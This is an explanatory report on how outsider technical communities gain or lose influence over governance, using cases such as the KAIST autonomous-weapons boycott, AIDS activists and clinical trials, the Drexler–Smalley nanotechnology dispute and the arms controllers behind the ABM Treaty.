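# How outsider technical communities gain or lose influence over AI governance

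## What outsiders, agendas and influence mean

An outsider technical community is a group of people who understand a technology well but have no formal power in the body that sets the rules for it. Cryptographers, open-source programmers, molecular biologists and researchers who worry that artificial intelligence could cause harm have all formed such groups. AI governance, which those researchers try to influence, includes laws, treaties, technical standards and the rules that companies set for themselves. This report is about what allows such groups to change the rules, and why they so often fail.

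Two campaigns by AI researchers against lethal autonomous weapons, which select and kill targets on their own, had different results. In April 2018, 50 researchers declared a boycott of all work with KAIST, a South Korean university, because they feared that one of its centres was developing such weapons with the arms company Hanwha Systems. KAIST soon stated that it would not work on them. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) compares this boycott with an open letter of July 2015, which some 4,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed by 2020 and which was part of a wider push for an international ban. According to Belfield, that push had put the weapons firmly on the international agenda by 2020 but had not won the ban. Although far more researchers signed the letter, they were asking for much more, and from many governments instead of one university.

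### Outsiders and venues

Scholars of British politics have long divided pressure groups into insiders, whom officials consult, and outsiders, whom they do not. Wyn Grant, the political scientist who developed the distinction, reviewed it in *Pressure Politics* (2004) and thought it still had some validity, though changes in British politics had opened it to new criticism. The distinction is rough, since even among the groups that officials consult, *Interest Groups and Public Policy* (Maloney, Jordan and McLaughlin, 1994) found a divide between a few with privileged status and a larger number in weaker positions. *Interest Group Strategies* (Binderkrantz, 2005) surveyed all national interest groups in Denmark and found that most of them both contact officials and members of parliament directly and run media campaigns or mobilise their members. The two kinds of activity go together, so a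 group that publishes open letters may well be in direct contact with ministers too.

A firmer test of whether someone is an outsider is whether they have formal power, meaning they can vote, sign, veto or rule in the venue that decides the question (an agency, court, legislature, standards body or company). The answer depends on the venue, the issue and the date. *Patterns of Dynamic Multilevel Governance and the Insider-Outsider Coalition* (Sikkink, 2005) makes a similar point about access. The UN's Economic and Social Council lets non-governmental organisations apply for consultative status, while the World Trade Organization had no such provision when Sikkink wrote. Within one democracy, groups can press freely on almost every issue but have no access to monetary policy if an independent central bank sets it.

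Some people are hard to classify because they are insiders to one decision and outsiders to another. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, an advisory board whose 52 members included academics, wrote ethics guidelines and policy recommendations. Belfield reports that Commissioner Margrethe Vestager strongly indicated that the coming EU regulation would rest on this work. A professor in the group was an insider to the guidelines because she helped decide their text. She was an outsider to the regulation, though one with unusually good access, because the European Parliament and the member states' governments pass EU laws and she had no vote in either.

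An engineer at a leading AI company is an outsider to government, but whether she is an insider at the company depends on the decision. If a model's release needs her approval, she is an insider to that decision. The 3,000 Google employees who signed a 2018 letter against Project Maven, the company's contract with the US Defense Department, were outsiders to the contract decision because they had no authority over it. Testifying before a legislature further complicates an engineer's position, because she is both an expert and an employee of a company with a stake in the law.

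A former activist who takes a job at an agency becomes an insider to that agency's decisions but remains an outsider to the courts and the legislature. Her old colleagues are still outsiders, though they now have a contact at the agency who will talk to them. If she signs a rule they wanted, the community has had influence only if both the rule contains something the community worked out and another official in her position would have signed something else.

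A drawback of drawing the line this way is that formal power and real power can differ. A minister's trusted friend may sway more decisions than a junior legislator with a vote, so "outsider" does not mean "weak". The advantage is that an observer can apply the label before knowing who won, which would be impossible if "outsider" meant the losing side.

### Lobbies, movements and advocacy networks

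Other kinds of outsiders also try to change technology policy. A lobby represents an interest, usually that of a client or employer. A social movement relies on numbers and on its members' willingness to protest or disrupt. The advocacy network, a term from Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink's book *Activists beyond Borders* (1998), is the most similar to a technical community. A rapporteur's report from the Carnegie Endowment quotes their definition, in which members are bound together by "shared values, common discourse, and dense exchanges of information and ...". Values are the main bond in an advocacy network, whereas members of a technical community are bound by knowledge and may agree about how a system works while disagreeing about what anyone should do with it.

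Mukherjee and Howlett (2015), in *Who Is a Stream?*, sort the actors by task instead. Epistemic communities, networks of experts with shared beliefs and a common policy aim, define the problem. Instrument constituencies promote a favoured tool, such as emissions trading. Advocacy coalitions push for their preferred option to be adopted. Mukherjee and Howlett add that only evidence can show how much these groups' memberships overlap in a given case. They overlapped a great deal in the campaign over autonomous weapons, where AI researchers signed letters as experts, joined the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, talked privately with diplomats and helped with videos meant to go viral. Any of these acts might have swayed officials through a technical result, an employer's money, public support or a moral argument, so it helps to examine each one separately.

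### Agendas and policy windows

The standard vocabulary for how issues reach government comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). The agenda is the set of issues officials are paying serious attention to at a given time. The decision agenda is the shorter list of issues up for a decision. An issue can spend years on the agenda without reaching the decision agenda, as usually happens to technical worries that officials find interesting but not urgent.

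Kingdon explained movement from one list to the other by three largely independent "streams", which *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) describes plainly. In the problem stream, attention shifts abruptly from one problem to the next, often after a striking event. In the policy stream, researchers, officials and interest groups slowly refine possible solutions, which must be workable, fit the specialists' values, have a reasonable cost, and be acceptable to the public and elected politicians. The politics stream consists of the motives of those in power, which shift with the national mood or a change of government. A policy window is the short period when the three streams come together and a new policy becomes possible, though most windows close before anyone uses them.

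Policymakers' attention shifts faster than anyone can design a workable rule, so the design has to exist beforehand. Kingdon described advocates waiting with their solutions for a suitable problem to appear. Cairney and Zahariadis add that policymakers may give a problem sustained attention only once they know of a solution. A technical community that only raises the alarm may therefore fail even to hold their attention.

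*From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026), a review of this literature, cites Thomas Birkland's finding that the effect of a disaster depends on how clear its causes and harms are, whether the public already cared, and whether organised groups were ready to use it.

Later scholars split the window in two. In the model of Nicole Herweg and colleagues, which Signé summarises, an agenda window produces a proposal, and a separate decision window determines whether it passes. Veto rights and party numbers matter most in the decision window. In Øvald's 2024 revision, the agenda window produces only a commitment to act, and politicians who build coalitions then take over from the people who raised the issue. Michael Howlett and colleagues also describe participation narrowing. Many people can help set the agenda, but only formal authorities make the decision, so outsiders have the least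 access at that stage. Participation widens again when the policy is put into practice.

In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis report the complaint that researchers use Kingdon's terms without agreeing on what they mean. "Policy window" is the easiest to misuse. If the only evidence that a window was open is that a policy passed, the window doesn't explain why it passed, so researchers need to identify the event or change of government that opened it.

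### Five levels of influence

Getting on an agenda is already a form of influence. Keck and Sikkink distinguished five stages of influence, which Sikkink's later chapter *The Information Paradox* restates: creating an issue and setting the agenda, changing what governments say, changing procedures, changing policy, and changing behaviour. A slightly altered list is more useful for technology policy, because rules that change behaviour one year may be gone the next.

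| Level | What changes | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Officials treat the issue as serious | Hearings, speeches, agenda items |
| Framing | Officials accept an account of what kind of problem it is | Terms and categories in official texts |
| Formal decision | A body with authority adopts, rejects or withdraws a measure | Votes, rules, rulings, contracts |
| Implementation | People act differently because of the decision | Budgets, staff, inspections, altered products |
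| Durability | The measure outlasts the conditions that produced it | Survival through elections, lawsuits and repeal attempts |

Framing is the least visible of these and often the most important, because how a problem is defined determines which remedies and experts seem relevant. Cairney and Zahariadis give the example of tobacco, which governments have at various times understood as a source of jobs and tax revenue, a legal product that harms those who choose to use it, a public danger that needs regulation, and part of an epidemic. Economists are the natural advisers when the issue is jobs and revenue, and doctors are when it is an epidemic.

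A community can draw attention to an issue without policymakers adopting its framing. Signé describes a 2024 study by Schiff of how AI was discussed on social media and in the US Congress. Public attention led policymakers' attention when the discussion was about AI's economic side but not when it was about ethics, although Congress was growing more interested in AI ethics at the time.

A campaign that succeeds in drawing attention to a problem can also seem to have made it worse, which Sikkink calls the information paradox. When campaigners in the 1990s made violence against women a single international issue, women began to report abuse that they had earlier taken for granted, and the problem seemed to grow. Critics can then cite figures that exist only because of the campaign as evidence that it achieved nothing. A rising count of reported AI incidents would need to be interpreted with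 the same caution.

### Blocking and building

Communities also make different kinds of demands. A blocking demand is a demand to stop or remove a proposed or existing measure, as when cryptographers opposed the Clipper chip, a US government plan for encryption to which the state would hold a key. A building demand is a demand to create and maintain a new rule or institution. Blocking may take only one win in one venue, though the group has to return if the proposal does. A group that wants to build something has to get through all five levels, and it depends on others to fund, staff and defend what it has won.

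Slogans are a poor guide to whether a demand is a blocking one. "Stop killer robots" sounds like blocking, but governments would have to draft, join and enforce a treaty against autonomous weapons. The KAIST boycott's demand was fully a blocking one, because the university could meet it by declining to do something.

The same people may also move from one kind to the other. Sikkink describes labour and environmental activists who feared that international trade bodies would override protections they had won at home. They first tried to defeat the treaties that set up those bodies. When that failed, they pressed the bodies to allow more democratic participation.

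### Telling influence from coincidence

When a community asks for something and it later happens, that is weak evidence that the community caused it, because governments and companies have many reasons for what they do and campaigners have an incentive to claim credit. It helps to trace who proposed the idea or wording and when, to ask what would probably have happened without the community, and to look for other causes, such as commercial interest, an election or pressure from a stronger group.

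In April 2018, researchers threatened to stop working with KAIST unless it gave an assurance that it would not build autonomous weapons, and KAIST soon gave one. That sequence suggests the boycott had influence. Without it, KAIST would probably have said nothing, since universities seldom announce unprompted that they will not build such weapons. It is less clear whether KAIST would have built any. Belfield writes that KAIST "clarified" its position, and if its research centre never had such plans, the boycott changed a public statement but not the research. The quick response makes slower causes, such as a change in defence policy, unlikely. Bad publicity is a more likely cause, but the boycott generated much of it. The boycott very probably produced a formal commitment, but showing that it also influenced implementation would require knowing the centre's projects before and after that April.

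The states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN arms treaty, agreed in late 2013 to consider autonomous weapons, so the open letter of July 2015 cannot have put them on the UN's agenda. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, launched in early 2013, is a more likely cause. Belfield credits AI researchers with key roles in winning over arms-control organisations and in establishing the UN process, but Belfield worked at a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk and so belonged to the community whose achievements the paper counts. Another possible cause is that governments had already used the same forum to negotiate over landmines and blinding lasers, which gave arms-control groups a familiar route for a new weapon. The researchers' contribution is hard to separate from the campaign's, since many of them were working inside it.

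## Boundary work: who gets to count as an expert

The AI researchers who campaigned against autonomous weapons wanted governments to listen to them as experts. Officials can rarely check expertise themselves, so they rely on signs of it, such as a university post, a prize or the good opinion of other scientists. When two groups give conflicting advice, the group that officials regard as the real experts has a large advantage.

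The sociologist Thomas Gieryn called the contest over expert status "boundary work", meaning the effort to describe science or expertise so that some people fall inside it and others outside. *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (Gieryn, 1983) starts from the old philosophical problem of what separates science from everything else. Karl Popper had proposed that a scientific theory must be refutable by data in principle. Robert Merton had pointed to the norms scientists share, such as organised scepticism. By the early 1980s many scholars thought these attempts had failed, because the supposed marks of science also turned up elsewhere or were missing from what scientists actually did.

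Gieryn noticed that people distinguish science from non-science every day. Schools teach chemistry but not alchemy, and the US National Science Foundation funds some physicists but no psychics. He therefore treated the boundary as a practical matter, which scientists try to settle in their own favour because it determines who gets research money and who is heard as an expert. American taxpayers were then paying about $1 billion a year for basic research in universities, and courts and legislatures were calling scientists as witnesses.

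He found that a profession is likely to do boundary work in three situations. It may want to expand into territory another profession holds. It may want a monopoly, and so expel rivals who claim the same title. Or it may want to protect its autonomy, and so blame outsiders for the harm its work makes possible.

### Tyndall and the phrenologists

Gieryn's example of expansion is John Tyndall, a physicist who lectured at the Royal Institution in London and wanted more public money and teaching posts for science. The churches stood in his way because they had authority over how people explained nature and what schools taught. Engineers did too, because many Victorians believed that practical men had built the steam engine and the telegraph without help from science.

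Tyndall described science differently to deal with each obstacle. Against religion, he described it as useful and empirical. In the 1870s he encouraged a proposal to have the nation pray for the patients of one hospital and then compare death rates before and after, though nobody ever ran the experiment. Against engineers, he described science as theoretical and pure. He said that the engineer wanted to make money while the scientist wanted to know the causes behind the facts, and that nobody asked about the practical value of Homer's *Iliad*. Presenting science as high culture gave it a better claim to state funding, because William Gladstone, prime minister for much of the period, often argued that industrialists could pay for research that would earn them profits.

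Gieryn argues that Tyndall had several honest descriptions of science to choose from, because science really is both practical and theoretical, and that his interests guided the choice. It is less clear whether the campaign worked. Public spending on civil research reached £2 million by 1914, or 3.6 per cent of all civil expenditure, but Tyndall had been dead for two decades by then, and Gieryn writes only that the campaign "seems to have" helped. Tyndall lost a direct contest with engineers over how to light Britain's lighthouses. He had advised the Board of Trade on the subject since 1866, but resigned in protest in 1882 because the Board preferred the engineers' advice.

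The monopoly case comes from Edinburgh in the early nineteenth century. Phrenologists believed that the brain consisted of separate organs for faculties such as benevolence or wit, and that they could judge a person's character by feeling the bumps on the skull. Their leading local advocate, George Combe, had a popular reputation as a scientist until at least 1820. The city's anatomists tried to discredit him, arguing that his religious mission clouded his judgement, that his theories were too vague to refute, and that he appealed to the public because no competent anatomist would back him. The philosopher William Hamilton tested Combe's claim that the cerebellum, which Combe thought controlled sexual activity, was larger in men, and found the opposite. Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one.

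Combe did boundary work of his own. He compared himself to Galileo, whom the experts of the day had also rejected, and told audiences to observe nature for themselves. But Edinburgh University refused him its chair of logic, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a phrenological section. Anatomists and psychologists later took over some phrenological ideas without accepting the phrenologists as fellow scientists. Yet Combe successfully lobbied for rehabilitation programmes in prisons, arguing that prisoners should train for work that suited the faculties phrenologists claimed to detect by feeling their heads. A group can therefore lose its standing among scientists and still influence policy, if the officials in charge don't share the scientists' view of it.

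### Basic or useful: the 1982 report on secrecy

In August 1982 the US Defense Department blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due to be presented at an optical engineering conference in San Diego. The papers were unclassified, but some concerned lasers for military communication, and scientists from the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe were attending. The Reagan administration wanted tighter control over scientific publishing, and academic cryptographers had already clashed with the National Security Agency over their own papers. The National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the US government, set up a panel on the question with members from science, industry and government. Its report, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, came out that September, and Gieryn uses it as his example of scientists protecting their autonomy.

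The panel first distinguished producing scientific knowledge from using it. It argued that university scientists sought knowledge as an end in itself, and that their papers contained theories and data, not instructions for building hardware. Open research therefore accounted for very little of what the Soviet military had gained from the United States. Most of it had come from legal purchases of equipment, espionage, illegal trade and resale through third countries. Controls on publication would also discourage scientists from working in sensitive fields and cut American researchers off from subjects in which the Soviets were strong, such as plasma physics. The panel concluded that the country would be safer if it left nearly all scientific communication free and kept its technical lead, a strategy it called "security by accomplishment". It also pointed out that federal funding for universities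 had stopped growing about 15 years earlier.

Gieryn noticed that the panel argued against controls on university research by calling it "basic" and far removed from weapons, and argued for funding by calling it essential to American technology, including military technology. Both claims can be true, because basic knowledge may take years to become a product. But the panel drew a sharp line between basic and applied research when it opposed controls, and blurred the line when it sought support. It even remarked that in many fields the distinction was "becoming less relevant".

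Gieryn wrote before the dispute was settled, and he noted that by early 1983 the administration had begun reviewing how to control sensitive papers. In 1985, however, President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189, which adopted a version of the panel's line as policy by providing that the results of "fundamental research" should stay unrestricted as far as possible. Universities and industry had also pressed for openness in the meantime, so the report's wording was at most one cause.

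### How AIDS activists became experts

Unlike Gieryn's scientists, who mostly defended or extended a boundary from the inside, AIDS activists in the United States crossed one from the outside. In autumn 1988, members of the protest group ACT UP gathered at Harvard Medical School with chains and fake blood and gave the new students a mock course outline. One topic was whether the pursuit of "elegant science" was destroying the activists' community. *Impure Science* (Epstein, 1996) opens with this scene because the protesters were making a technical complaint about how researchers designed clinical trials, the experiments that test whether a drug is safe and works.

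AIDS activists first attacked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, for being too slow. By the late 1980s they had realised that faster approval was of little use when there were few drugs to approve, so they turned to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose AIDS Clinical Trials Group ran the publicly funded trials. Demonstrations of more than 1,000 people at the FDA in 1988 and the NIH in 1990 made officials pay attention, but demonstrations were poorly suited to arguing about trial design. Epstein (1995), in *The Construction of Lay Expertise*, identifies four ways the activists made themselves credible on that subject.

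AIDS activists learned the science, usually by starting with the plan for one trial and working backwards to how the drug acted, how the virus reproduced and how the government approved treatments. Mark Harrington, a scriptwriter who had studied German art and film, stayed up one night listing every word he needed to understand, and his list grew into a fifty-page glossary for ACT UP members. The virologist Douglas Richman recalled that Harrington's first lecture to the researchers was so inaccurate that he would have punished a medical student for it, but said Harrington later became a "very sophisticated important contributor". Brenda Lein, a San Francisco activist with a mohawk and seven earrings in one ear, found that researchers assumed she knew nothing until she began to speak.

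Activists also persuaded researchers that they spoke for patients. Researchers needed people with HIV to enrol in trials and follow the rules, so they had a practical reason to deal with anyone who could influence patients. Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute responsible for the trials, thought activists would help his staff understand how their programmes would be received by the people they were meant for.

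Most early trial subjects were middle-class white men. Activists argued on moral grounds that women, drug users and minorities had an equal right to experimental treatment, and on scientific grounds that results from a narrow group might not hold for everyone who would later take the drug. Researchers who wanted uniform subjects had to answer both arguments.

Finally, the activists took a side in an existing dispute among doctors. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein of Yale had distinguished "fastidious" trials, which use similar patients and strict rules to get clean data, from "pragmatic" trials, which accept the variety of patients doctors treat. Terry Sutton, an activist with an infection that threatened his sight, could not join a trial of a drug he hoped would save it because he had already taken another drug. Activists argued that such rules spoiled the data they were supposed to protect, since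 desperate patients lied to get into trials or secretly took other medicines during them. Some statisticians and many community physicians agreed. The activists therefore only had to persuade officials that one group of scientists was right, not that laypeople knew better than scientists.

Researchers loosened the entry criteria for AIDS drug trials, recruited more varied subjects and allowed patients to take other medicines during trials. Activists became full voting members of the NIH committees that oversaw AIDS drug development and sat as representatives at the FDA meetings that considered new drugs. By the first section's test, those with votes were no longer outsiders to the committees' decisions. According to *AIDS and Objectivity*, a review of Epstein's book in Issues in Science and Technology, the conflicts over AIDS drugs fundamentally transformed how the FDA operates. Doctors who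 favoured pragmatic trials might eventually have won some of these changes, but Epstein found that the activists generally had to fight for their places.

They also had advantages that most patient groups lack. The leading activists were mainly white, middle-class and well-educated men. They drew on organisations that the gay rights movement had built before the epidemic, and on communities that included many doctors and scientists. Thousands of angry people were ready to demonstrate if negotiations failed.

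Success split the AIDS movement between "lay expert" activists, who had mastered the science and grown closer to the researchers, and "lay lay" ones. As hopes of a quick cure faded, some of the experts, especially on the East Coast, moved back towards fastidious trials because they wanted firm evidence about which drugs worked. Others accused them of conservatism and of losing touch with patients. Many also resented white men's easier access to officials. These tensions contributed to formal splits in AIDS organisations in several cities. Epstein quotes one activist who later went to medical school as saying, "I never represented people with AIDS. I represented activists," but he saw little or no evidence that the researchers had co-opted the activists in any fundamental sense.

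### How Drexler's idea left nanotechnology

K. Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* popularised the word "nanotechnology". For Drexler it meant molecular assemblers, proposed machines that would build almost anything by guiding reactive molecules into place with atomic precision. He predicted enormous benefits but warned that assemblers able to copy themselves could threaten life on Earth. He co-founded the Foresight Institute in California to prepare society for such technologies, and in 1991 he received a doctorate in the subject from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

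Granqvist and Laurila (2011), in *Rage against Self-replicating Machines*, traced the field of nanotechnology from 1986 to 2005 through interviews, futurist newsletters, news items in the journal *Science* and congressional hearings. Futurists and science fiction writers first made the public and the government receptive to it. Scientists then applied the word to chemistry and physics at the scale of 1 to 100 nanometres, much of which they were already doing. The US government used that broader meaning when it launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, and the futurists soon became marginal. But the scientists could not fully control the idea, because the public still associated the word with tiny robots.

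Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry and a leading advocate of federal nanotechnology funding, tried to break that association. In *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, Baum (2003) introduced four letters between the two men in *Chemical & Engineering News*. Smalley had argued in 2001 that an assembler would need tiny fingers to control every atom in a reaction, and that these fingers would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers, and that his machines would bring whole molecules together in the right position, as enzymes do to speed up reactions in living cells.

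Smalley accepted that enzymes do precise chemistry, but said that the known ones need water, and that nothing that works in water can make steel or a silicon crystal. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes or living cells. Computer-controlled conveyors would press molecules together in a dry environment, and exact positioning would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley replied that pushing molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, and that the list of reactions reliable enough to use would be "very, very short". Drexler thought he had already dealt with such objections in a 1992 technical book.

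Both men were doing boundary work as well as debating chemistry. Drexler accused Smalley of attacking a straw man and called for an independent scientific review. Smalley told Drexler that he lived in a "pretend world". He described reading the best essays by Houston schoolchildren, nearly half of whom assumed that self-replicating robots were possible, and wrote, "You and people around you have scared our children." Baum reports that Smalley thought talk of such dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology. Yet Smalley said that Drexler's book had started his own interest in the field.

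The same argument reached Congress. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), in the version a committee sent to the floor, called for a study of whether "molecular manufacturing" was technically feasible, when it might arrive and what research it would need. The House passed the bill by 405 votes to 19, according to NIH's summary, *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*. The final law, the U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), changed the subject of the study to "molecular self-assembly", the process in which molecules arrange themselves into structures, which chemists had already shown to work. The law kept self-replicating machines on a list of topics for a separate study of responsible development, so Congress asked for advice on the safety of Drexler's machines but no longer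 asked whether anyone could build them.

The published letters cannot explain the change of wording, since they appeared on 1 December 2003, only two days before the Act became law. Smalley's earlier attacks may have contributed, but lobbying by the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group, is a more direct possible cause. *Molecular Nanotechnology* (Rawstern, 2003), a page campaigning to restore the original study, reproduces a journalist's account of the lobbying. In it, an Alliance executive said that the group's leaders had complained about the study to Senator John McCain's staff and urged the government to favour technologies that could reach the market within about 15 years. Mark Modzelewski, who ran the Alliance, mocked critics of the change as "pseudo-pundits" living in their mothers' basements. This evidence is second-hand and from a hostile source, but the description of the lobbying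 came from the Alliance's own executive.

Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, argue that deciding who could speak for nanotechnology was a political process that affected funding and legislation. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, draw a lesson from nanotechnology for AI policy researchers, who were also divided, in their case over near-term and long-term concerns. They argue that nanotechnology's public quarrel wasted a chance to get politicians engaged in developing it responsibly. That is plausible, but the quarrel hurt Drexler's side more, because it lost the study it wanted while mainstream researchers got their funding.

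Credentials alone cannot explain why Harrington gained a hearing and Drexler lost his, since Drexler had a doctorate in his subject and Harrington had no scientific training. Researchers needed the activists because trials could not run without patients, and the activists had allies among established doctors. Chemists did not need Drexler, and his warnings threatened their funding. The activists' proposals could also be tried out in the next trial, while no one had an assembler to examine.

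### What the theory leaves out

Boundary work explains who gets heard better than it explains who is right. The anatomists had selfish reasons to expel Combe, but they were also correct that nobody can read a person's character from the skull. Gieryn's account of the dispute would be much the same if they had been wrong. In his later book, *Cultural Boundaries of Science* (1998), Gieryn examined disputes over cold fusion, organic farming and other subjects and found no stable criteria that absolutely separate science from non-science. That conclusion is little help to an official who must choose between two advisers. For example, an official who knows that Smalley worried about funding still doesn't know whether precise chemistry is possible without water.

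The theory is also easy to apply to any dispute once the result is known. People in an argument nearly always describe themselves as the serious ones, so an analyst can find boundary work on the winning side and call it the cause. But the losers do it too, as Combe and Drexler did. Gieryn conceded that boundary work does not always succeed, and he claimed only to identify when people are likely to use it. One safeguard is to make a prediction that could turn out false, for example that a group will describe its work differently when it wants money than when it wants to be left alone. The 1982 panel fits that prediction.

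The sociologists of science Harry Collins and Robert Evans argued that real competence matters as well as the appearance of it. In their 2002 paper *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, they accepted that sociologists had been right to question the automatic authority of scientists, but said this left open how far participation in technical decisions should extend. They proposed settling this by looking at what people know. Someone with "contributory" expertise can do the work of a field. Someone with "interactional" expertise can't, but knows enough of its language and ideas to hold a serious conversation with those who do. People can have either kind without a degree, and a degree in one field does not give them either kind in another.

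The AIDS case supports them on the main point. Researchers did not admit everyone who protested, and Fauci said that some activists had no idea what they were talking about while others were more brilliant than some of the scientists. Richman changed his view of Harrington when Harrington's knowledge improved. But outsiders can also gain entry through pressure, without such knowledge. At a 1992 conference on Lyme disease, the organisers reinstated several rejected talks after patient groups demanded them, and an angry member of the programme committee told *Science* that "there is science and there is nonscience".

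Critics of Collins and Evans, including Sheila Jasanoff and Brian Wynne, objected that the scheme takes for granted which questions are technical. Whoever decides that has power, because the decision determines whose expertise is relevant. The designers of a trial that turned Terry Sutton away considered his exclusion a sensible precaution against statistical bias, while Sutton thought the rule punished patients for having sought treatment early. Knowledge of statistics could help both sides estimate how much bias his enrolment would add, but not decide how much was acceptable when he was going blind.

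## Epistemic communities: experts who agree and advise governments

Gieryn's theory is about who gets to count as an expert. The American political scientist Peter Haas asked what happens when recognised experts agree with one another and officials need advice. He called such a group an epistemic community, from the Greek word for knowledge. The term was older, but Haas (1992), in *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*, gave it the definition most scholars still use.

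An epistemic community is a network of professionals whom others recognise as competent in a field and whose knowledge bears on policy there. Its members may come from several disciplines, but they share four things. The first is values, which give them a reason to act. The second is causal beliefs about what produces a problem, and so about which policies would reduce it. The third is tests of validity, the standards by which they judge whether a claim in their field is sound. The fourth is a policy enterprise, a particular set of problems they work on, presumably because they think people will be better off as a result. For example, toxicologists would form an epistemic community if they wanted to protect children, believed that leaded petrol harms them, accepted the same blood tests as evidence and worked to get the lead removed. Agreeing about the blood tests would not be enough on its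 own.

Members of an epistemic community set their own tests of validity, and Haas doubted that outsiders could always apply them. These tests and professional training therefore keep other people out of the community and limit their influence on the debate, much as boundary work does. Haas also accepted that a community's consensus might be wrong. His theory is about how agreed knowledge affects policy, whether or not that knowledge is true.

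### Uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalisation

Haas's causal chain begins with officials who are uncertain what to do. Their success may depend on what other governments choose, or their actions may have many consequences that nobody can fully estimate. They need someone to explain how a process works and what would happen if they intervened in it, which more statistics would not tell them.

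Officials often don't notice how little they understand until a crisis. In a crisis, leaders cannot tell who their allies will be or which policy will keep them in office, and standard procedures may stop working, so they may turn to specialists they would otherwise have ignored. Sometimes the specialists cause the crisis themselves by publishing a finding that reaches the news.

In the second step, interpretation, experts explain the causes of a problem, and their values and assumptions affect the explanation. They can rule out some options as unworkable, and Haas quotes the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who called defining the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power". They can also change what a government believes its interests to be. A government that saw a chemical as a valuable export may start to see it as a cause of cancer among its citizens.

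An epistemic community's influence becomes institutionalised if its members take posts in ministries and international secretariats, or if officials write its assumptions into treaties and procedures. Adler and Haas (1992) concluded in *Epistemic communities, world order, and the creation of a reflective research program* that a community's influence lasts mainly through the institutions it helps to create.

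Haas did not expect experts who agreed to influence governments every time. Earlier studies of American regulation had found that scientists had only slight and passing influence, and when experts were divided, officials tended to decide on political grounds. Powerful states could still limit the experts' influence. He also noted that leaders sometimes consult experts to justify a decision they have already made, or to have someone to blame if it fails.

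### Professions, coalitions and networks

Members of a profession share methods and knowledge but not a policy aim. Economists are a profession, but a group of Keynesian economists working for the same policies could be an epistemic community. An interest group has an aim but need not have a shared explanation of the problem. Haas proposed a test: members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate if new evidence undermined their causal beliefs, but an interest group would not. In one of his examples, whaling, the cetologists, who study whales, differed from both the industry's managers and the environmental lobby. Good evidence that a whale population could survive hunting would oblige cetologists to accept some hunting, but a campaigner who thinks it wrong to kill whales would have no reason to change position.

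The political scientist Paul Sabatier's advocacy coalition framework, from the late 1980s, covers a wider set of people. A coalition may include legislators, officials, lobbyists, journalists and researchers who share basic beliefs about a policy area and work together for a decade or more. Sabatier arranged their beliefs in layers. Convictions about matters such as liberty and equality hardly ever change, beliefs about the policy area change rarely, and opinions about details such as budgets change most easily in response to evidence. Major policy change usually needs an outside event that shifts power between rival coalitions.

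An epistemic community can be one part of such a coalition. In *Epistemic Communities*, a review of the research, Dunlop (2011) points out that Haas did not rank the four things members share, so his theory doesn't predict which of them experts would give up to keep their allies.

Keck and Sikkink's advocacy networks resemble epistemic communities even more closely, because both have shared values. According to Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, the two differ in where their policy aims come from. Members of an epistemic community must base theirs on expert knowledge, or they lose their authority with officials. This distinction is hard to apply in practice, because an expert may not know whether evidence or conviction came first.

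### Arms controllers and the ABM Treaty

By the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union had missiles that could destroy each other's cities, and both were developing interceptors to shoot them down. A group of American scientists and strategists came to think that missile defence was dangerous. Many of them were at Harvard, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force.

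Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and a surprise attack would destroy 900 of the other side's. The remaining 100 could still ruin the attacker's cities, so neither side dares to strike first. If one side builds 100 reliable interceptors, they will be of little use against 1,000 missiles, but they could stop the 100 survivors. That side could now strike first and escape retaliation. Its opponent would build more missiles, and in a crisis might fire first for fear of losing them. On this theory, each country was safer if the other could always retaliate, and limiting defences would slow the race to build offensive weapons.

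Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traces how this theory became policy. Nobody had fought a war with nuclear weapons on both sides, so leaders relied on abstract models to predict what one would be like, and the arms control community supplied them. Several members entered or advised the Kennedy administration in 1961, including Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer who became the president's science adviser. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, came to accept the argument and in June 1967 put it to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who was not persuaded that defensive weapons were the problem. American scientists also argued for it with Soviet colleagues at private conferences. The US government then based its negotiations with the Soviet Union on these ideas. In May 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each to two defensive sites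 with at most 100 interceptors per site. Two years later they cut the limit to one site.

There were other reasons to limit missile defences. Interceptors were expensive, and an attacker could confuse them with cheap decoys. People living near the planned American sites did not want nuclear-armed interceptors in their suburbs, and in August 1969 the Senate split 50 to 50 on whether to stop the programme. Soviet leaders had reason to fear a technological race against a richer country. Some restraint was therefore likely without the theory. But cost and local protest would more naturally have led each government to build less on its own. Unlike those pressures, the community's theory explains why two rivals signed a treaty that left most of their own people undefended.

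The arms controllers were not typical outsiders. Cross notes that the US government initially selected the group Adler studied, so the case partly shows officials listening to advisers they had chosen. Adler found that the group was a collection of factions that shared common ground against their rivals. Donald Brennan, who edited one of the field's founding books in 1961, later supported missile defence and popularised the acronym MAD, for "mutual assured destruction", to mock the idea that vulnerability made people safe.

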